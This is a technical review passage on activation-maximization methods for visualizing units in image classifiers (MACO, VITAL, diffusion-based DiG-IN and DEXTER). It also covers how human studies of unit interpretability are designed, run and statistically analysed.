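For example, in a row of one white pixel and three black ones, moving the white pixel along the row changes the phases of the waves but none of their magnitudes. Earlier experiments had found that people recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO leaves the phases free and fixes the magnitudes.

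1. Calculate the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This has to happen only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with a set of phases, and convert the result back into an image.
3. Crop the image at random, to about a quarter of its size on average, and add faint noise.
4. Run the crop through the network and calculate how the activation would change with each phase.
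5. Adjust the phases, leave the magnitudes alone, and repeat for 256 steps.

Written as a formula, the search looks for

φ* = argmax of the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))))

where F⁻¹ converts waves back into pixels and the average runs over the random crops and noise, τ.

The search can shift a fine stripe sideways to increase the unit's activation, but it can't make the stripe stronger than it is in an average photograph. Fixing every magnitude also fixes the norm of the image, because the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm in 2009, but their constraint still allowed images made entirely of fine noise.

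MACO needs photographs only for the average magnitudes, which contain no objects, so it can't supply a ready-made dog, as a generator might. But the image must contain a natural amount of contrast even if the unit responds to very little of it, and the rest appears in areas irrelevant to the unit. Fel and colleagues fade out these areas with a transparency mask. They average the gradients at each pixel over the whole search and make the pixels with small averages more transparent.

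More natural images excite the unit less. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average score of the chosen output unit was 5.1 with the full method. It rose to 11.7 when the researchers removed the mask, the cropping and the noise, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that some cues a network uses may only appear in images with unnatural magnitudes.

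### MACO's human study

To find out whether the images help people, Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, in which a participant chooses which of two partly covered copies of a photograph excites a unit more. They recruited 191 people online and analysed 174, after excluding 17 who had scored significantly below chance. Each person saw one of four kinds of reference:

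- images made with the method of *Feature Visualization*
- MACO images with the transparency mask
- MACO images without the mask
- no images.

Each participant answered 57 questions, covering 19 output units in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The units stood for classes such as "peacock", "hot dog" and "broccoli".

In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers kept the original placement of the squares covering parts of the photographs. The square meant to leave the activation high often landed on the background, and participants without reference images got 83% right. For the main study, the researchers put this square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

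They analysed the odds of a correct answer, or the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The differences in the last two rows come from subtracting values in the other rows.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 | yes |
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 | yes |
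| MACO without mask, against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 | yes |
| MACO with mask, against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 | yes |
| Older method, against no images | 0.26 | 1.3 | no |
| MACO without mask, against MACO with mask | 0.23 | 1.3 | no |

If people without images were right 60% of the time, these odds would correspond to about 79% with unmasked MACO images and 66% with the older ones, so MACO's advantage is substantial. Fel and colleagues also conclude that the older images do not help, but this is less certain. The estimated benefit of the older images is about twice the standard error of the other comparisons, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The mask is meant to show people what matters, but it did not measurably help.

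Participants did worst on the vision transformer, but this doesn't show that its images were less informative. The researchers placed the squares separately for each network, and their statistical model assumed that the differences between networks were the same for all participants, including those who saw no images. The transformer's questions may simply have been harder. People did at least as well on ResNet-50 as on the much shallower VGG16, so depth alone doesn't explain the results.

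All of the units came from the output layer, which limits what the study shows about hidden units. Once a participant recognises broccoli in the reference images, the best answer is usually the copy in which more broccoli is visible. Giving participants the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. A hidden unit may respond to part of an object or to a texture, in which case recognising the object may not be enough. Fel and colleagues show MACO images for hidden channels of vision transformers, but they did not test these on participants. No group saw natural photographs, the references that worked best in earlier experiments, so the study can't show whether MACO works better than they do.

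### VITAL matches an image to real features

VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' method, matches the distribution of an image's activations to that of real images instead of maximising one activation. For an output unit, the real images are 50 random photographs of its class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

Suppose that a channel in an earlier layer gives the sorted activations 0, 1, 2 and 9 for the real patches, and that it gives 7, 0, 8 and 6 at four positions in the synthesised image. Sorting the second list gives 0, 6, 7 and 8. VITAL pairs the two lists by rank and reduces the average squared difference:

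[(0 − 0)² + (6 − 1)² + (7 − 2)² + (8 − 9)²] / 4 = 12.75

The search therefore strengthens the 8 slightly and weakens the 7 and the 6. If the channel detects ears, one ear remains and the two extra ones fade. The method ignores positions, so it controls how much of each feature appears but not where. This may be why all the methods that Görgün and colleagues tested, including their own, had trouble with objects that have complicated spatial arrangements, such as an ambulance.

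VITAL uses layer-wise relevance propagation to filter irrelevant features out of a hidden unit's image. This method starts from the unit's activation and passes shares of it back through the network according to how much each earlier activation contributed. VITAL multiplies each activation by its share, or relevance score, before matching. If an ear and some grass both give an activation of 8, with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0, the values to match become 7.2 and 0, so the search isn't pushed to draw grass.

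The researchers normally left this filter off for output units. When they switched it on for "agaric", a mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour beneath it, without the stem. They describe the choice as a trade-off between an image that people can interpret and one that is faithful to what the network uses. Without the filter, the image showed a more complete mushroom but was less faithful.

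They also added photographs from other classes to the reference set for ResNet-50's output units and checked the resulting images with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text. CLIP identified the class in 66.6% of the images made without the added photographs, but in only 47.3% of those made with 20 of them. ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the second group correctly. The reference photographs therefore seem to help make the images recognisable, and some of what made the first group recognisable was not needed to make the network choose the class.

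### What people made of VITAL's images

Görgün and colleagues tested the images on 58 volunteers, who did three tasks.

In the first task, participants read a class name and rated how well images fitted it, from 1 to 5. In the second, they saw photograph crops that strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well the synthesised images matched them. The second task compared VITAL only with MACO. For both tasks, the researchers report about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) for VITAL as for the other methods.

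In the third task, participants saw an output unit's image without a label and described it in a word or short phrase. The images came from VITAL, MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics but works only for output units. A text encoder converted each description and the class name into lists of numbers, which were compared for similarity. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the others. At the 5th percentile, similarity was still close to 0.5 for VITAL, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

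The third task is good evidence that VITAL makes output units' images easier to recognise, because participants had no label to suggest the answer. The second task is the only one of the three about hidden units, and its design favoured VITAL. VITAL fits its images to the features of strongly exciting patches, and participants then scored how much the images resembled such patches. A high score shows that the fitting worked, but not that the image reveals anything about the unit that the patches don't. If the patches contained grass that doesn't affect the unit, an image with grass could have scored higher than one without it.

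In an additional study, 42 participants did the occlusion task for four output units and nine hidden units of ResNet-50. They also rated their confidence, with 3 as the highest possible rating.

| Method | Output units: correct | Confidence | Hidden units: correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not possible | not possible |
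| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| *Feature Visualization* | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

This is the most direct evidence that a newer constraint helps people predict what hidden units respond to, but the difference is small. The percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method for the hidden units, of which 120 would be correct with VITAL and 112 with MACO. If the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because each person gave many answers and all the answers were about the same nine units.

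The high scores also suggest that the task was easy. In 2021, people scored only 67% on hidden units of Inception V1 with images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and 60% without any images. In the study by Görgün and colleagues, people scored 87% with images made by the same method on a deeper network. The study reports no scores for people without reference images, but in MACO's pilot such people reached 83% when the squares were badly placed. Much of the 95% may therefore not be due to the images.

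Comparisons with MACO also depend on how researchers run it. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of the MACO images made for it to the intended class, and only 2% at a higher resolution, although the researchers found those images easier to read. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers correctly identified 82 to 97% of the MACO images made for a related network, ResNetV2. The networks and settings differed, but the gap is too large to treat either set of images as typical of MACO.

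### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Stable Diffusion, which most of this work uses, removes noise from a compressed code, and a decoder turns the final code into a picture. A text prompt guides the steps.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used such a model to visualise single units. If z_t is the noisy code at step t and ε is the model's estimate of the noise in it, one step calculates

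clean estimate = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

next code = √α_(t−1) · clean estimate + √(1 − α_(t−1)) · ε

where α rises from near 0 to 1 as the code gets cleaner. The first line removes all the estimated noise, and the second puts a smaller amount back. None of this is random, so the starting noise and the text codes completely determine the picture. This makes it possible to search for a picture that excites a unit.

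1. Choose random starting noise and a text prompt.
2. Run all the denoising steps, decode the picture, and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient backwards from the unit to the pixels, then through the decoder and every denoising step.
4. Use it to adjust the starting noise and the text codes, and repeat.

The text codes can differ from step to step, so the unit's gradient can influence coarse layout and fine detail separately. As in DGN-AM, the search changes the picture only through a network that generates realistic images. Nobody has to know beforehand what the unit responds to, which matters for hidden units because no one could write a suitable prompt for them. Augustin and colleagues maximised and minimised the activation of one ResNet-50 unit that other researchers had linked to the class "fiddler crab", and identified it as a unit associated with sand.

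Stable Diffusion is a far stronger prior than MACO's average magnitudes, and the concern that a generator adds its own content applies at least as much to it. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion models a promising way to achieve photographic realism, but warn that they could introduce artifacts that make the images less faithful.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) also applies activation maximization to a diffusion model itself, visualising features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. The search starts from an image the model generates with the feature artificially strengthened, and it tends to settle on a nearby interpretable maximum. This keeps the result plausible, but the result may depend heavily on the starting image.

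*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of codes. A language model fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence. The weights of both models stay fixed. The gradient of the chosen unit's activation passes back through the picture and the language model to a list of adjustable numbers in front of the sentence, which influence how the language model fills the blanks. The gradient is very weak by the time it reaches these numbers, so the method also records which word has given the best average activation in each blank and adjusts the same numbers to make the language model more likely to choose that word.

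The result is a picture and a short list of words. One classifier was trained to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background usually indicated the answer. The words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of them names a bird, which correctly suggests that the classifier relied on the background. A hidden unit that responds to something without a name would be much harder to describe this way.

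Carnemolla and colleagues also measured how much the search improves on simply typing the class name into Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 pictures for each of 30 classes and counted how many the classifier put in the intended class. For the 15 classes that it recognises by the object itself, the class name gave 86.4% and the optimised words gave 87.9%. For the 15 that depend on accompanying features, the figures were 43.1% and 63.0%, so the search found something that the classifier uses and the name leaves out. Researchers can't run the same check on a hidden unit because it has no name to type.

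One hundred paid online workers judged pictures synthesised for hidden units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. The pictures came from DEXTER or from DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method by some of the same researchers. Each worker saw 15 pictures, each paired with a photograph that highlighted the region that mattered to the unit, and said what the two had in common: shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these or nothing. The pattern of answers differed significantly between the methods (p = .032). Workers chose "nothing" less often for DEXTER's pictures and more often saw a similarity in meaning or context. They more often saw a similarity in shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's pictures.

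Carnemolla and colleagues take this as a sign that DEXTER's pictures better match what the network attends to. For a unit that detects a texture, however, a matching texture is more useful than a matching setting, and a picture that shares only the setting could mislead. The workers judged how closely pictures resembled one highlighted region and did not predict how the unit would respond to any new photograph.

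## How should human judgements of these images be collected?

Studies of what people learn from pictures of hidden units have produced figures from 4.3% to over 90%, partly because they gave participants very different tasks. People who can't name what a set of pictures has in common may still pick the right photograph, or accept a word like "lamp" when a researcher suggests it. Researchers have mainly used five tasks.

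| Task | What the participant does | What the answer is checked against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous naming | says whether the pictures share an object, and names it | other people's answers | clear textures and shapes count as failures |
| Checking a description | says whether a supplied phrase fits most of the pictures | other people's answers | the phrase suggests what to look for |
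| Forced choice | picks the photograph that excites the unit more | the unit's activations | people can rule out the wrong photograph |
| Locating | clicks where a feature appears in a new photograph | a map of the regions that matter to the feature | people may simply click on the main object |
| Free description | writes what the pictures seem to be about | the pictures and other people's descriptions | an obvious description may score well |

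Only the forced-choice and locating tasks test a participant's idea of the unit on a new photograph. In the other tasks, people can agree with each other and still be wrong about the unit. This is also true of the three tasks Görgün and colleagues used for VITAL, in which participants compared images or descriptions with class names or with patches already known to excite the unit.

### Checking a supplied description

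*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units automatically by matching the image regions that activate them to concepts that people have marked in the images. To check whether the labels made sense to people, Bau, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 photographs for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The units came from an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million pictures of scenes.

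In a longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues explain that some of the phrases came from three raters, who each wrote one for every unit and scored their own confidence. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed. They counted a unit as interpretable if raters then judged its phrase valid. In conv5, 194 of the 256 units (76%) passed. For these units, a second group of raters accepted the human phrases 91% of the time and Network Dissection's labels 71% of the time. The raters saw both kinds of phrase in random order without knowing where each came from, so a preference for human work can't explain the difference.

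This 76% is hard to compare with the 4.3% of conv5 filters whose AM images raters consistently saw as an object, because almost everything about the two studies differs. Gale and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show single objects. Zhou and colleagues found more object detectors in networks trained on scenes, perhaps because a scene is made up of many objects. Zhou's raters also saw patches of real photographs, while Gale's saw synthesised images.

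The studies also accepted different concepts. Of the 194 interpretable units, 12 had phrases for colours, 23 for textures, 8 for materials and 16 for parts of objects. Gale and colleagues told their raters to look only for objects, animals and places. Counting only the 114 object units and 21 scene units lowers the share from 76% to 53%. This is still twelve times 4.3%, so the choice of concepts explains only part of the gap.

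Some of the rest probably comes from the task. A unit could pass Bau and colleagues' check even if the three original raters had written three different phrases, as long as later raters accepted the most confident one. More than one phrase can also fit the same patches. For one conv4 unit, the human phrase was "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk". A rater looking at patches of crosswalks could reasonably accept both, but only "horizontal lines" implies that the unit would also respond to a shirt with horizontal stripes.

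Raters rejected 63% of the automatic labels in conv1, where the available concepts fitted the units poorly. But these labels were the best matches the method could find, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often people would accept a random phrase. Showing raters each unit's patches with a phrase from another unit would measure that.

### Forced choice on nine networks

Forced choice avoids the problem of choosing words. Zimmermann and colleagues used it in 2023 to test whether people understand the units of larger networks better. Their nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million pictures with captions. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, which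 was almost a decade old. Networks that classified photographs more accurately were no easier to understand, and with AM images people's scores tended to fall as the network's accuracy rose.

Settings tuned to make AM images for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, and sometimes the best setting differed between two units of the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the search for each unit and checked that the finished images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Weak activation can't explain why these images helped less than photographs, although it might still have affected the AlexNet ratings.

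Each worker did 40 real trials and five obvious "catch" trials. The researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one catch trial, finished implausibly fast, or chose the same screen position in over 90% of trials. Only 76,000 of 133,310 trials passed every check. None of these rules depends on how many real trials a worker got right, which is important because excluding people for low scores raises the average even if everyone is guessing. The main study of MACO did exclude people for scoring below chance.

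Running such an experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares pictures. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to imitate human judgements of how similar two images look. For each query photograph q, the program calculates

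Δ(q) = average similarity to the high references − average similarity to the low references

and then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α · [Δ(q_high) − Δ(q_low)])

where q_high is the photograph that really excites the unit more and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. Suppose q_high has a similarity of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, and q_low has 0.4 and 0.5. The two differences are 0.3 and −0.1. If α were 5, p would be σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

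The scores correlated with human accuracy at .98 for whole networks and .80 for single units, where random variation in the human results limits the correlation to about .82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the scores to predict human accuracy on untested units. They picked the units with the 42 highest and 42 lowest scores in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

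The automated measure made it possible to compare more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about .80 to .91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −.5). These comparisons used photographs as references, so they don't rank networks by how well people understand their AM images, although the same program can also score AM images.

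The program predicts human scores on the forced-choice task almost as well as the data allow, without any information about the unit or any concept of a beak or a stripe. A high score may therefore mean little more than that the photographs exciting a unit look alike. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training, its average score was above chance before training began, because many of the untrained units responded to colour. The score rose to about .93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple features, such as a blue background, give way to more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

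### Right answers from uninformative pictures

Participants in a forced-choice trial can also succeed by using the low references alone. If these all show corn and one query photograph shows corn, the participant can choose the other photograph without any idea of what excites the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this helps. They took ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from the 2023 study. They kept the low references but replaced the high ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what excites the unit.

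| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct with uninformative high references | 60.0% (58.1 to 62.0) | 53.6% (51.3 to 55.9) |
| Correct in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

Both results are significantly above 50%. ResNet-50 was 3 points ahead in the original scores but about 3 points behind when measured from its own baseline. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw accuracy can't be used to compare networks.

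Their evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the new ranking. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3, so the participants had an advantage on ResNet-50 that had nothing to do with its high references. But subtracting the baseline is only one way to correct for it. If people know the answer in a fraction k of trials and otherwise succeed at the baseline rate c, then

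k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

This gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 ≈ 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 ≈ 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control therefore removes the reason for ranking ResNet-50 higher, but doesn't give a firm reason to rank it lower. Zimmermann and colleagues had planned to treat only differences of at least 10 points as practically relevant, so their main finding, that no network stood out, still holds.

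Researchers use these scores as evidence that people know what excites a unit. A participant who rules out corn has learned something true about the unit, but knowing one thing that doesn't excite it is a much weaker achievement. Borowski and colleagues' earlier control couldn't reveal this problem because it removed the low references along with the high ones. Colin and colleagues ran their control with photographs, so the equivalent baseline for AM images is unknown.

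### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to rule out. They studied only the last layer of the image encoder in six vision transformers. In each network, they used a sparse autoencoder to extract several thousand features, hoping that each would stand for one concept. The results therefore concern directions that combine many units, rather than single units.

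To choose comparable features, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and picked the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per network, but only between 545 and 1,305 different features, since some features were picked for several photographs.

In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO alongside nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. A method called RISE produced the heatmaps by covering random parts of a photograph and recording how the feature's activation changed.

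In the locating task, participants clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. Let p be the share of pixels in the photograph's heatmap that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average. The score is

- 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

For a feature confined to a small area, most pixels are cooler than the average, so m might be 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one hotter than 40% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel exactly at the average scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level.

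However, 0.5 is not what a blind guess would score. A random click lands below the average with probability m and scores 0.25 on average when it does. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore

0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

which is 0.5 only if m is 0.5. If m is 0.8, it is 0.35. Guesses on tightly confined features thus score lower, yet the networks with the most confined features got the highest scores, so this flaw doesn't explain the ranking. A more serious possibility is that people clicked on the main object whatever the references showed. The features were chosen for their importance to classifying photographs, so many of them probably lie on that object. Clicks from people who saw only the new photograph would measure this, and the paper reports none.

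In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they used CLIP to compare each description with crops of the nine photographs showing where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with crops for a different feature gave a baseline of 0.19. To score agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The task covered about 300 features per network.

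The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives median scores for the first three measures and the average for confidence.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | .274 | .273 | .259 | .260 | .266 | .253 |
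| Agreement | .493 | .519 | .433 | .458 | .440 | .443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The two DINO networks learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. These four general-purpose networks are the same size as ViT-B but did worse on all three measures of understanding. Plausibility scores should be compared by their distance above the baseline of 0.19, because the raw scores look almost identical. ViT-B is 0.083 above the baseline and SigLIP is 0.063 above it, about a quarter less.

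ViT-B still led the locating task when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, but ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. The researchers found no significant relation between people's scores and how well a network classified images, but with only six networks they could have missed a strong one. The automated comparison of 835 networks did show a negative relation.

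People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding, as it had been with AM images in the 2023 study. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last in locating and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Colin and colleagues report correlations of only .34 between confidence and plausibility and .30 between confidence and agreement. Asking people whether an image makes sense to them therefore cannot replace testing what they can do with it.

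The experiment can't show whether the synthetic images helped, because every group saw them. The instructions called them one of three "hints" and warned that they might look bizarre. People may have relied entirely on the other two, the photographs and heatmaps. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, replacing some of the photographs with AM images had made no measurable difference.

### Designing a rating study

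To estimate how many of a network's units give recognisable images, researchers should choose units at random and report how they did so. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit from it, so that large layers would not dominate. In AlexNet, this would give each conv5 filter 16 times the chance of each fc6 unit, because fc6 has 16 times as many units. The result would be an average over layers, which can differ from the proportion of all units that give recognisable images. Colin and colleagues selected features by importance, which suits a study of how a network classifies photographs but leaves out the many features that rarely matter. Those features may be harder or easier to understand.

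Some of the panels that raters judge should not come from trained units. In a study like Gale and colleagues', the essential control is a panel made from random codes. Panels for units in an untrained network would serve a different purpose, because the search would maximize the activation of a real unit that training had not shaped. This is worth checking because the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance.

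Random combinations of trained units make a third useful control. When Bau and colleagues mixed the conv5 units of their scene network this way, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, although the mixed layer contained the same information. The highest-activating patches for some combinations still looked consistent, and only a test on the whole dataset showed that the match was weaker. If raters recognise objects as often in panels for random combinations as in panels for single units, the ratings are no reason to treat single units as special. Blything's open version of the AlexNet task would make such controls easy to add.

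Chance performance has to be measured with people, using the same task and the same kind of pictures. The 60.0% for ResNet-50 shows how far it can be from the theoretical 50%, and the 53.6% for ViT-B/32 shows that one network's baseline can't stand in for another's. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

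To test what AM images add to other explanations, one group would see photographs and heatmaps, and another would see the same photographs and heatmaps plus the synthetic image. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the synthetic image. A third group, shown only synthetic images, would show how well they work when no suitable photographs are available.

How many raters each unit needs depends on whether the researchers want an average for the network or a verdict on each unit. Suppose r people judge each of n units, and write s² for the variance of the units' true scores and w for the average variance of a single answer around its unit's true score. If the answers are independent, the variance of the overall average is

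s²/n + w/(n · r)

A fixed budget fixes the total number of judgements, n · r, and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as n grows, so the average is most precise with as many units as possible and one judgement for each. For example, 2,520 judgements could cover 84 units with 30 raters each, as in the 2023 study. If the average accuracy is 80% and the units' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.8 points. With one judgement for each of 2,520 units, the standard error would be about 0.8 points.

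Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2. Randomly chosen sets of 60 units gave averages within about 0.006 of the full result, on a scale from 0 to 1. This understates the error for a whole layer, because each set contains most of the 80 units tested. Their figures imply that single units' scores vary by about 0.10, so 60 units from a layer of thousands would have an error of about 0.013. This larger error strengthens the case for testing many units.

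One rater per unit is useless, however, for finding out which units are recognisable, or what share of them reach 80% agreement. Even five raters often misjudge a unit near such a threshold. With 30 raters, the estimate for a unit that 80% of people recognise has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to screen many units with a few raters, then show the ones that pass to a larger, new group. The first answers should not count towards the final score, because some units will have passed by luck. The new group should also rate a sample of the units that failed, to estimate how many recognisable units the screening missed.

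Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. In the AlexNet study, 21.7% of the answers for conv5 were "yes". Two people who answered at random at this rate would agree with probability

0.217² + 0.783² ≈ 0.66

mostly by both saying "no". Cohen's kappa, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends for checking whether people interpret an explanation alike, removes this amount:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

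If raters agreed in 75% of cases, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.66)/0.34 ≈ 0.26, which is much weaker agreement than 75% suggests. For names and descriptions, comparing answers about different units gives the chance level. Colin and colleagues set their baseline for plausibility in much the same way, but they gave none for agreement. Without one, it is hard to tell how good an agreement of .519 is, because two short descriptions of unrelated features are bound to have something in common.

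Finally, whoever decides whether two names match shouldn't know which answer would support the hypothesis. Gale and colleagues' coders did know, while Bau and colleagues hid the origin of every phrase. Using a model as the judge removes the coder's expectations but not every bias. When Colin and colleagues used CLIP, descriptions of CLIP's own features were rated the most plausible among the four general-purpose networks. When they used another model, BLIP, the same descriptions came second to last among all six networks. Researchers can instead use human coders who work blind, and can mix names from control panels into the coders' list.
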